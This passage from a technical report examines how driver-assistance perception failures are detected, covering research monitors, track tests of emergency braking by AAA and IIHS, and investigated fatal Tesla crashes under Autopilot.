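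They restored the budget by calibrating a separate threshold for each condition, but the detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false objects per image in the DAWN weather categories, and between 43 and 117 at night on BDD100K. A planner that treated a hundred false objects as real could hardly drive. The car would also have to detect which condition it was in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators failed to single out fog.

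The guarantee does not penalize false objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which introduced the method that Taylor and colleagues reproduced, shows a photograph in which the detector labels the moon a kite, an error that does not count against the guarantee. Some other conformal methods bound the error in the position or label of detected objects but ignore missed ones.

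Conformal prediction is better at setting a threshold before the drive than at raising an alarm during it, because a 20 percent bound doesn't identify which objects the detector has missed in the current image. The bound also can't be lower than the share of objects that the detector never draws a box around.

### Consistency between sensors and over time

Health checks can miss errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines, gives the example of a robot that grasps the wrong cup without triggering an alarm. Comparing the outputs of different sensors can reveal some of these errors.

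*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this idea from single components to a whole perception system. Its software represents the system as a network of modules and outputs, and adds tests that compare the outputs. It then searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed tests.

Suppose the lidar and radar both report an obstacle 40 metres ahead and the camera software reports none. A single fault in the camera module would explain this, while any other explanation needs two faults, so the monitor identifies the camera as faulty. With only two sensors, it could detect a disagreement but not determine which sensor was wrong. If the lidar and radar had both mistaken an overhead sign for an obstacle, the outputs would be identical and the monitor would identify the wrong module. Antonante and colleagues work out limits of this kind,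 which depend on how much redundancy the system has.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In realistic scenarios, the method detected failures early enough to stop the car before a crash, and it typically took less than five milliseconds to run. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the failures and recreated them in simulation, which is an easier test than unknown failures on the road.

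Many cars already make one such comparison when they require camera and radar to agree before emergency braking. If the two disagree, the car doesn't emergency brake, whereas a monitor would make the car slow down or issue a warning. These uses conflict because a radar that reports every bridge as an obstacle would also set off the monitor at every bridge.

Software can check for errors with a single sensor by comparing its detections over time. A car that was in the lane 0.1 seconds ago can't have vanished, so if its bounding box disappears, the software can infer an error. This check catches objects that the tracker has lost and labels that keep changing, but not a trailer that the software never detected, because the detections are consistent from one image to the next.

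### Monitors that read a detector's activations

An image passes through many layers inside a detector, and each layer produces a grid of numbers called activations. Even if the final layer outputs no detection, the earlier activations may differ between a scene that the detector handles well and one in which it misses something. Engineers can train a second, smaller network, called a monitor, to recognize the difference. They run the detector on labelled data, mark the frames in which it missed an object, and train the monitor to predict those marks from the activations. The monitor can then work on the road without labels.

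Robotics researchers have long tried to predict failures. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how Gurau and colleagues used past observations to predict a robot's perception performance, so that a human could take over in time. Kuhn and colleagues trained a model on data from before past disengagements to predict new ones. A disengagement is when a self-driving car hands back control. Later monitors used a detector's internal features to predict its average precision on each frame. But Keser and Knoll point out that this average can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian, so recent monitors predict missed objects directly.

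Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, did this for CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes, a public set of 20-second drives. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one labelled road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user counted as detected if CenterPoint predicted an object of the right class within 3 metres of it. CenterPoint failed in 15.25 percent of the 6,019 test frames.

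TRIM condenses each frame's activations into a few statistics and combines them over four consecutive frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised the monitor's AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. Flagging frames whose highest confidence score was low gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, at least one of which gets a high score.

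The monitor is much less useful when it has to catch nearly every failure. To catch 95 percent of the frames with a missed object, TRIM also flagged 75.9 percent of the frames without one. At the test's failure rate, that means an alarm in about 79 percent of all frames, and only 18 percent of those alarms are correct. At a setting that caught half of the failures, it still flagged 23.9 percent of the frames without a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose it as one signal among several.

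A variant that predicted failures half a second ahead scored 0.697, and one that predicted them 1.5 seconds ahead scored 0.687. These scores may partly reflect detection of existing misses rather than early warning, because an object that the detector misses now will often still be missed half a second later.

LFA, the monitor by Keser and Knoll, does the same job for two camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. It combines data from four layers of the network, using learned weights. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, it failed to flag 3.1 percent of the frames in which the detector missed an object. Its other published scores imply that roughly three in ten of its alarms there were false. Detector failures were probably common in this test, since a busy street scene often contains a distant car that the detector misses. If failures were rare, that share of false alarms would be a poor result.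 On KITTI, a smaller set of German street images, LFA failed to flag 21 percent of DETR's failures at the chosen setting, while an older monitor that uses only the last layer failed to flag 6 percent.

#### Do the activations add anything?

A monitor that predicts failure from a network's activations may not need them, because the system's ordinary outputs may contain the same information. Advani and colleagues tested this on two networks. LaneSegNet maps the lanes, and they counted a failure when its lines were off by more than half a metre on average. VAD plans the car's path directly from camera images, and they counted a failure when the planned path was more than 2 metres, on average, from the one a human driver had taken.

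In both cases, a monitor that used no activations did better. The LaneSegNet monitor used only the predicted lanes, while the VAD monitor used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". Adding the activations to either monitor produced no statistically clear improvement. The table compares these results with those for object detectors.

| System and data | Failure to predict | AUROC with activations | AUROC without activations | Source |
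|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, nuScenes | Missed object | 0.704 | 0.436 (top score only) | Yatbaz and colleagues |
| DETR, KITTI | Missed object | 0.912 | 0.854 (scores) | Keser and Knoll |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | Missed object | 0.842 | 0.735 (scores) | Keser and Knoll |
| DETR, BDD100K | Missed object | 0.805 | 0.798 (scores) | Keser and Knoll |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Missed object | 0.716 | 0.701 (scores) | Keser and Knoll |
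| LaneSegNet, OpenLane-V2 | Inaccurate lane lines | 0.780 | 0.825 (predicted lanes) | Advani and colleagues |
| VAD, nuScenes | Path far from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 (path, motion and command) | Advani and colleagues |

The audit doesn't refute the activation monitors for object detectors, because it measured errors in lanes and paths that the networks had produced, and its lane test left out missed lanes. An object missing from the output should be harder to infer from the output. Still, the audit's criticism has some merit. TRIM's comparison used only the highest score in the frame, when it could have used the number, size and position of all the boxes. And on BDD100K, the larger and more varied of Keser and Knoll's two datasets, the plain confidence scores beat both older activation monitors on AUROC and came close to LFA. None of these studies tested whether activations improve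 a missed-object monitor that already uses everything the detector reports.

The audit also raises doubt about what a good AUROC means. One test was to predict whether VAD's path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where these errors were most frequent, every monitor did little better than chance. A missed-object monitor could take a similar shortcut by learning that crowded scenes contain more misses, and none of the published scores rules this out. Such a monitor would score well on city streets but report a low risk on an open highway with one trailer across it.

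### Correcting the picture during the drive

If software has information on how its perception tends to fail, it could also allow for the error without raising an alarm. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) built such a system for a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle, much as driver assistance does.

The researchers first drove the car in the CARLA simulator in 20 kinds of weather and recorded about 5,000 pairs, each matching the perception software's report with the true situation. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network to estimate which true situations could have produced a given report. If the software reports a 30-metre gap in fog, for instance, the set might include gaps from 18 to 34 metres. The car then acts as if the most dangerous situation in the set were the true one.

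The researchers tested 54 combinations of road shape, weather and steering method. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception software, it hit the other vehicle or left its lane in 45, which were all the combinations with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those drives by only 2.8 percent on average.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe as long as the system's set of possible situations always contains the true one, but on new test data it did so only 91.2 percent of the time. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true situation had fallen outside the set at some point. The guarantee therefore depends on the network that models the detector's errors, and that network, like the detector, is imperfect. Training and testing it in the same simulator probably improved its results. The system also gives the driver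 no signal of how uncertain its perception has become.

### How many alarms would be true

Dangerous misses occur in so few frames that even an excellent monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor checks 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly flags 1 percent of good frames. It would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 100,000 contains a dangerous miss and the monitor catches 95 percent of those, it would raise 0.34 true alarms an hour, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be true. The 1 percent rate is optimistic, given that TRIM flagged 75.9 percent of good frames to catch 95 percent of its much broader class of failures.

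Drivers would not tolerate this many false alarms, and a driverless car that braked at every alarm would hardly move. Designers can improve the ratio mainly by waiting to see whether an alarm persists and by ignoring alarms about things outside the car's path. The table extends the example to show the effect of both. It assumes that false alarms come in runs of 20 frames and dangerous misses in runs of 10, that waiting half a second removes 90 percent of the false runs, and that only 2 percent of the remaining false runs concern something in the car's path. These values are invented. For simplicity, the table also assumes that the monitor still catches 95 percent of the dangerous runs.

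| When the monitor raises an alarm | False alarms per hour | True alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every flagged frame | 360 | 0.34 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Once per run of flagged frames | 18 | 0.034 | 1 in 530 |
| Only if the run lasts half a second | 1.8 | 0.034 | 1 in 54 |
| Only if it also affects the planned path | 0.036 | 0.034 | About 1 in 2 |

Grouping frames makes sense because the tracker can usually bridge a single missed frame, so one miss rarely matters. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports on longer losses in simulated highway drives, where the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the car's perception. Losses of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it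 as new and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

A monitor that needs half a second to confirm an error takes longer than the 0.4 seconds after which the simulated cars got into trouble. At 69 mph, a car travels about 15 metres in that half second. How long the software should wait depends on what it does next. Easing off the accelerator after two suspicious frames does little harm if the alarm is false, but hard braking needs more evidence.

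Checking the planned path helps more in the example, and *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing so. They argue that perception fails too often for a car to fall back on a safety manoeuvre every time. Their software starts with a failure that another monitor has found, such as an obstacle that the radar detects and the camera misses. It builds an alternative picture of the road that includes the obstacle, predicts how everyone will move in both pictures, and compares how dangerous the car's planned path is in each.

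The comparison uses a measure of danger, for example how close the car comes to the nearest vehicle. If A is the danger in the picture the car is using, B the danger in the alternative and θ the highest acceptable level, the software estimates

P(B > θ given that A ≤ θ).

This is the chance that the plan is unsafe in the alternative picture when it looks safe in the current one. It should be close to zero for a missed car parked behind a barrier and close to one for a missed trailer across the lane. Only a high value triggers an alarm.

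The test used 100 perception failures built from NuPlan, a collection of driving data. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of dangerous failures caught, was twice that of the best earlier method. It also predicted collisions early enough for the car to respond. But the method works only if the first monitor finds the failure and at least one module has perceived the scene correctly. If the camera and radar both miss the trailer, the software has no alternative picture of the scene to compare.

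### What benchmark scores leave out

Every score above depends on human-drawn labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecks images from four well-known datasets, including KITTI, and finds objects that the original labels omit. If the detector also misses such an object, the benchmark counts the frame as correct and trains the monitor to treat it as safe.

Missing labels can also make a false alarm look justified. Keser and Knoll show two frames in which LFA raised an alarm although the labels recorded no error. The detector had found distant vehicles and a bicycle that nobody had labelled, and Keser and Knoll suggest that LFA had picked up on a real gap. This seems too generous an interpretation, because objects the detector had found were not on their own a reason for an alarm.

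Most of the tests also use recordings, so an alarm can't affect what happens next. If a car slowed down in response to an alarm, its cameras would capture different images a second later, and the software might then detect the object. Tests on recordings can't measure this effect, or whether frequent false alarms would make the car dangerous to the traffic behind. In the simulator studies, the car's response does affect later images, but the images are artificial and the studies test a limited set of failures.

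Alarms would also be harder to score on real roads, because if a car brakes at an alarm and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false or it may have prevented a crash. *Physical AI* makes this point and adds that lead time, the interval between an alarm and the failure, is meaningful only if both events can be identified. The missed-object benchmarks mostly record whether a frame contains an error. They don't record when the system began missing a particular truck or how long the car had left to brake. TRIM and LFA also don't indicate which object is missing, so their alarms could signal a problem somewhere ahead but couldn't help the car determine where to steer.

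Carmakers disclose little about their self-monitoring software, so it is largely unknown how much of this runs in cars on sale. In its account of the San Antonio crash, for example, Ford described confidence thresholds and agreement between sensors but no separate monitor for missed objects. Tesla's software detects when its cameras are degraded, which is a different task from noticing a missed truck in a clear image. The industry is clearly interested, since Keser works for the car-parts supplier Aumovio, Kumar for Bosch and Veer for the chipmaker NVIDIA. But their research doesn't show that any production car uses these methods, and the published false-alarm rates give carmakers good reason to hesitate.

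## Track tests: does the car warn before it hits a crossing car or a trailer?

Anyone with a closed track can measure how a car behaves without access to its software. The tester chooses the obstacle and the speed, repeats the approach several times and records whether the car warns, brakes or does neither. Most published tests of this kind measure forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking while a person drives with driver assistance switched off. Cars that offer driver assistance usually rely on the same warning and braking systems as a backup.

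### Crossing cars at an intersection

The starkest results come from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022) tested four popular 2022 models: the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer, Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4. The obstacle was a soft target shaped like a small hatchback, carried on a low robot timed to arrive at the same moment as the test car.

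In one test, the test car and the target vehicle both travelled at 30 mph on roads that met at a right angle, so that the front of the test car would hit the middle of the target's left side. In another, the test car turned left at 10 mph, with its turn signal on, into the path of an oncoming target travelling at 25 mph. The cars also approached a stationary target from behind. If a car gave an alert, the driver lifted off the accelerator but didn't brake. Each car ran each test five times.

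| Test | Runs | Runs with a warning | Runs with braking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, 30 mph | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Stationary car ahead, 40 mph | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Car crossing at a right angle, 30 mph | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Left turn in front of an oncoming car, 10 mph | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The cars hit the target in all 40 intersection runs without warning or braking. The same cars warned and braked in all 40 runs toward a stationary car, so a broken sensor or a disabled system can't explain the failures. AAA had also sent the cars to dealers before testing for the latest software and, where necessary, recalibration.

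AAA's instruments recorded the dashboard and the car's motion, but not what the software had detected. The recordings therefore can't quite establish AAA's conclusion that the cars failed to detect the imminent collisions.

Another possible cause in the right-angle test is that the sensors pointed the wrong way, or that the software was designed to respond only to vehicles ahead. When two vehicles approach a crossing at equal speeds, each stays about 45 degrees to the side of the other. A forward camera with a 50-degree view covers only 25 degrees on each side, so no part of the target would come into view until less than half a second before impact. Radar with a wide enough view could easily have distinguished the target from a fixed object, because at 45 degrees the target's motion changes the closing speed by about 9.5 metres per second.

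The right-angle test is therefore a poor model of the Delray Beach crash, in which the trailer stayed nearly straight ahead of the Tesla. A car whose sensors have a wider field of view could pass AAA's test and still drive under a trailer on a highway.

The intersection results also matter because of how many people die in right-angle collisions. In US crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, AAA counted 7,431 such deaths, compared with 2,219 in rear-end collisions. AAA points out that standardized tests nonetheless concentrated on rear-end collisions, so carmakers had little reason to design for other types.

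### What has changed since 2022

Cars have improved a good deal since then. On 12 November 2026, AAA released new intersection tests of the 2026 Equinox, Explorer, Hyundai Tucson and Tesla Model Y, all of which now have emergency braking for intersections as standard. According to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026), all four avoided every collision in a standardized left-turn test. Four years earlier, the Equinox and the Explorer had hit the target in every left-turn run.

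The cars did worse when another vehicle turned into their path, and only the Model Y avoided a collision. The engineers made 74 runs in all. Some were left turns without the turn signal, and the Tucson did not respond in those runs.

Automatic braking to avoid rear-ending another car has also improved. AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024) reports that 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51 percent.

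Official US ratings still give carmakers little reason to work on crossing traffic. TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) lists the tests that NHTSA recently added to its rating programme, which cover braking for pedestrians, lane keeping and blind spots. Earlier additions covered forward collision warning and emergency braking, among other features. None of the listed tests specifically covers a vehicle crossing the car's path.

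Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, includes crossing cars in its 2025 and 2026 protocols. This gives manufacturers who sell in Europe a reason to fit wider sensors and to program the car to respond to traffic from the side. But the target in those scenarios is a car, so a good result would not show how the software handles a long trailer with a gap underneath.

### A trailer seen from behind

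The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, tests with a trailer, but the trailer is stationary and the car approaches it from behind. IIHS began using the trailer after finding that cars with top marks in its older test responded less reliably to large vehicles.

IIHS and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, drove five models from 2021 and 2022 at 50, 60 and 70 km/h towards 19 stationary vehicles and targets (Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois, 2024, *The effectiveness of forward collision warning systems*). The cars warned in about nine out of ten approaches to the standard soft car, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023). They warned in fewer than eight out of ten approaches to a school bus, a fire truck, a tractor-trailer and a box-shaped trailer. Warnings for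 vehicles other than passenger cars also tended to come later.

Crash records show a similar gap, so the difference is less likely to come only from track conditions. In an IIHS study of more than 160,000 crashes, front crash prevention systems were associated with 53 percent fewer rear-end crashes into passenger vehicles but only 38 percent fewer into medium or heavy trucks. Kidd suspects that the software doesn't handle the dimensions of very large vehicles well.

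The current IIHS procedure, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), uses soft car and motorcycle targets and a real trailer 16.1 metres long and 4.1 metres high. The trailer stands in the centre of the lane, facing the same way as the approaching car. Testers drive each model towards it at 50, 60 and 70 km/h, completing three valid runs at each speed. Because hitting a real trailer would be dangerous, the trailer test covers only the warning. The driver steers out of the lane when the warning comes, or 1.75 seconds before the expected impact if there has been no warning.

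To earn points, a car must warn on average at least 2.1 seconds before impact, or about 41 metres away at 70 km/h. The trailer is worth two points at each speed, or six of the 54 available. A car that never warned of the trailer could still score 48 and receive the second-highest rating, "acceptable". Since 2026, that rating has met this part of the requirements for the IIHS top award.

Most cars now do well with the trailer. In April 2024, only one of the first ten small SUVs in the new test earned a "good" rating, and two more were "acceptable" (IIHS, 2024). By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were good or acceptable (IIHS, *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, 2025). Cars with a good rating warned of the trailer in time in every run, and even those with a poor rating did so in most runs, but cars had more trouble with motorcycles.

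These results are encouraging for a car approaching a stopped truck from behind, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a truck crossing the road, because a trailer looks so different from the side. Neither AAA's nor IIHS's tests include a trailer crossing the car's path.

### A late warning and no warning are different failures

A late warning shows that the car had detected something. The Ford Escape avoided both the car and the motorcycle targets in the 31 mph runs of the 2024 IIHS test, but it lost points because its warnings came less than 2.1 seconds before impact. In AAA's 2022 tests, the Ford Explorer warned on average 1.8 seconds before it would have hit a stationary car at 30 mph, then braked by itself and stopped short in all five runs. In both cases the software had detected the obstacle early enough to prevent the collision, and the timing of the warning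 was partly a design choice. Many cars let the driver choose an earlier or later warning. AAA and IIHS both use the middle setting, or the next later one if there is no exact middle.

A warning can also be late because the software detected the obstacle late, and timing alone can't distinguish this from a deliberate delay. At 30 mph, the Equinox warned 2.9 seconds before impact but began braking only 0.9 seconds before, a second later than the Explorer's warning. Someone who saw only the braking might conclude that the Equinox had only just detected the target, when it had done so at least two seconds earlier.

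When a car gives no warning, a person watching the dashboard can't tell whether the obstacle was outside the sensors' view, the software missed it, or the software detected it but was programmed to ignore it.

Testers can sometimes tell these cases apart by changing something that doesn't affect how visible the obstacle is, such as the Tucson's turn signal. The oncoming car looks the same to the camera and the radar whether the signal is on or off. If the Tucson brakes only when the signal is on, the software most likely uses the signal to infer whether the driver intends to turn. When the signal is off, the software may predict that the Tucson will go straight and the two cars will pass safely. The failure to brake would then come from a rule about when to act, which better sensors wouldn't fix.

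The same approach would work with speed. The Mach-E's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A tester who didn't know this could discover it by running the test at 64 and 66 mph, because the obstacle would be about equally visible at both speeds. AAA's 2022 intersection tests used only one speed for each scenario, so they don't allow this comparison, and the lack of warnings in those 40 runs could have more than one explanation.

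The IIHS trailer test also can't always distinguish a late warning from no warning, because the driver steers away 1.75 seconds before impact. A car that would have warned at 1.5 seconds gets the same result as one that would never have warned. This doesn't matter to a buyer comparing ratings, since a warning at 1.5 seconds would be too late to score, but it makes it harder to work out whether the software detected the trailer.

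### Limits of track tests

#### Targets and surroundings

Soft targets let engineers test braking without wrecking cars. Their makers calibrate them to resemble a car to cameras and radar, but they may not look like real vehicles to every sensor. Kidd and colleagues found that targets from different companies did not always produce equivalent warnings, even though they represented the same vehicle. A car might therefore do better or worse with a real hatchback than with AAA's soft one. The IIHS test avoids this problem by using a real trailer, but it leaves out braking.

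The track tests also include few of the signs, bridges and parked vehicles found on ordinary roads. IIHS runs its tests in daylight and dry weather. It allows no other vehicles or objects within 3 metres of either side of the path, and any structure over the lane must be more than 5 metres above the ground. AAA's intersection had nothing to block the view of approaching traffic. The tests don't count false alarms, so a car that braked for every bridge could still get a perfect score.

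#### Speed and repetition

Track tests also use modest speeds. IIHS tests only go up to 70 km/h (43 mph), more than 30 mph slower than the Mach-E was traveling in San Antonio. The NTSB concluded that the circumstances of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes were likely beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle, though a new federal braking standard covers such scenarios.

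A car can do well in a small number of runs by luck. One that fails to warn in 28 percent of approaches to a stationary trailer would still have about a 5 percent chance of warning in all nine runs, if the runs are independent. Repeating the same approach also reveals little about whether the car would warn for trailers of other shapes or colours, or at other angles.

#### Software that changes

Results can also go out of date quickly. The Mazda CX-5's rating rose from poor for the 2025 model to good after its 2026 redesign, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*. The Model Y's pass in the new NHTSA tests covers only cars built on or after 12 November 2025. Software updates to cars already on the road may also improve detection or raise the threshold for a warning, and readers can't tell from the published rating which has happened.

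#### Tests with driver assistance switched on

A car may respond differently when driver assistance is controlling its speed, because cruise control can slow for an obstacle before emergency braking is needed. NHTSA (2026) has described a programme to test Level 2 cars in scenarios where a crash is imminent, such as when another vehicle turns into or across the car's path. The agency plans to vary the lighting, the speed and the driver's behaviour, including distraction.

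A large highway test broadcast in China in July 2025 also used cars with driver assistance, and manufacturers objected to its method. Whether or not they were right, such tests are hard to standardize. For example, when a lead car swerves away to reveal an obstacle, a small difference in following distance can determine whether the car behind has time to stop. Comparing models fairly requires several closely matched runs for each.

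Even a perfectly repeatable test shows only the car's outward behaviour. If a car hits a target without warning, testers need its internal data to know whether it detected the target and discarded the detection or never detected it. Consumer testers generally don't have that data.

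## Investigated crashes of driver-assistance systems

Crash investigators can sometimes get the internal data that consumer testers lack. They recover it from modules and memory cards in the wreck, usually with the manufacturer's help, and use it to work out what the software detected in the last seconds before the crash. Five fatal crashes in the United States between 2016 and 2024 show how much investigators can learn from such data. All five cars were using Level 2 driver assistance, so a system that gave no warning may have been working as designed. Each crash still raises the question of whether the system made an error, registered it and sent a signal in time.

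### Williston, 2016: a trailer across the road in daylight

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. An oncoming truck turned left across the highway, and the car went under the side of its semitrailer without slowing. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver.

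Poor visibility can't explain the crash. The sky was clear, and the sun was high behind the car. The NTSB calculates in its 2017 report that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. NHTSA (2017), which investigated the car model for a possible defect, estimates that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds.

Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables, along with error messages, for the 42 hours before the crash. Cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on the last trip, so it had been working that afternoon. It detected none in the final 95 seconds. The NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck or the impending crash, and concluded that the software had not detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The car kept its speed and gave no collision warning, although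 the data indicate that the warning and emergency braking were both switched on.

That conclusion is probably right, but the data don't show at which stage the system failed to detect the truck. The log would look the same whether the radar received no usable echo or the software filtered out a usable one as part of the roadside. Images from the crash might have shown what the camera captured, but the ones investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

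According to NHTSA, both the camera and the radar were poorly suited to detecting a crossing trailer. The camera used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, and its software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. Tesla had designed the radar system for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Emergency braking needed both sensors to agree.

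Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was designed for crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a 2015 Model S nor a 2015 Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a target crossing its path. An earlier NHTSA-sponsored research project by carmakers had found that systems recognized crossing targets very late or not at all, and that braking for them risked more false activations. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed.

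A system can perform as designed and still make a perception error. The software registered a clear lane when a trailer was across it, but because no component had broken, there was no fault to report. The car reported faults only after it hit the trailer, and investigators used the fault codes triggered by the impact to help establish the exact time of the collision.

The driver had also received alerts during the trip, all of them about keeping his hands on the wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. These alerts depended on steering-wheel torque, speed and whether there was a vehicle ahead to follow, so they would have come on an empty road too.

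### Delray Beach, 2019: a truck the software tracked inconsistently

Nearly three years later, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach in much the same way. This time it was 6:17 a.m. and still fairly dark, though the trailer had reflective tape along its sides. The NTSB's account is detailed enough to reconstruct the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
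| 12.3 | The driver turns on cruise control, set to 69 mph |
| 9.9 | He turns on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane and completes Autopilot |
| 7.7 | From here on, the car detects no hands on the wheel |
| About 4 | Another car passes in front of the truck, which then starts to cross |
| 0 | The car hits the trailer, with no collision warning and no braking |

The software had less time than at Williston. At 69 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road (at 0.8 g) needs about 60 metres to stop. To stop short of the trailer, the car would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact. That left roughly two seconds after the truck began to cross for the software to detect it and predict that it would block the lane. A warning to the driver would have had to come even earlier, because he also needed time to react.

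Tesla told the NTSB that its vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat. This seems to mean that the system detected the truck at some moments and lost it at others, though it could also mean that the system detected the truck throughout and only sometimes classed it as a threat. In the first case, self-monitoring software that compares detections over time could in principle have caught the error. The NTSB's brief gives no frame-by-frame detections that would show which happened, and it mentions no alert of any kind.

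The car might not have warned the driver even if it had tracked the truck better. Tesla said it had not designed the collision warning or emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. The lack of a warning at Delray Beach therefore doesn't show that the software missed the truck. The evidence for a perception error is Tesla's own statement about its vision system and the lack of any match between camera and radar.

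#### The hands-off alert

The car gave no hands-off alert either, again by design. Tesla had considerably shortened the delay before the first alert since the Williston crash, as the table shows.

| Tesla software | Speed | Delay before the first hands-off alert |
|---|---|---|
| Williston car, May 2016 | Above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Version 8, September 2016 | Above 45 mph | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle |
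| Delray Beach car, March 2019 | 25 mph | 60 seconds |
| Delray Beach car, March 2019 | 69 mph | About 25 seconds |
| Delray Beach car, March 2019 | 90 mph | 10 seconds |

At 69 mph, a car travels more than 2,530 feet (771 metres) during the 25-second delay before the first alert. The Delray Beach driver had used Autosteer for only 9.9 seconds when he died, so even if he had never touched the wheel, the alert would have come at least 15 seconds after the car reached the trailer. A shorter delay might have made him look up, but only by luck, because the timer did not depend on the truck.

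#### A warning that needs no detection

The car could have given a useful warning without detecting the truck. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic should cross. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and private driveways along the five miles of highway around the crash site, and noted that Level 2 systems can identify the type of road they are on. When the driver turned on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact, software with this information could have refused to start it or warned the driver to expect crossing traffic.

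Tesla didn't accept that its system needed such a limit. During the investigation of another crash, it told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain don't apply at Level 2 because the driver decides where the system is suitable. It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. Tesla has a reasonable argument about who is responsible at Level 2, but it seems a weak reason to leave out a warning that needs only a map, particularly for the hazard the software is least likely to detect.

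### Key Largo, 2019: missing data and a verdict

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged went through a stop sign near Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the Tahoe. The driver, George McGee, had taken his eyes off the road after dropping his phone. He later testified that he had believed that if the car detected something ahead, "it would provide a warning and apply the brakes" (WLRN, 2025).

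The question of whether the car had detected anything became tied to a dispute over who had the data. At the trial in 2025, lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla had repeatedly denied having this evidence, but a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data weren't there.

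The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that Tesla let drivers be reckless because Autopilot stayed on when they became distracted and worked on minor roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, replied that the company tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's braking, according to CarPro's *Tesla hit with 243 million verdict in fatal autopilot crash trial*.

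The lack of braking is hard to interpret because the driver was pressing the accelerator, which might have overridden the brakes even if the software had detected the Tahoe. That override wouldn't necessarily have stopped the car from sounding a warning, so whether a warning sounded is more useful evidence of what the software had detected.

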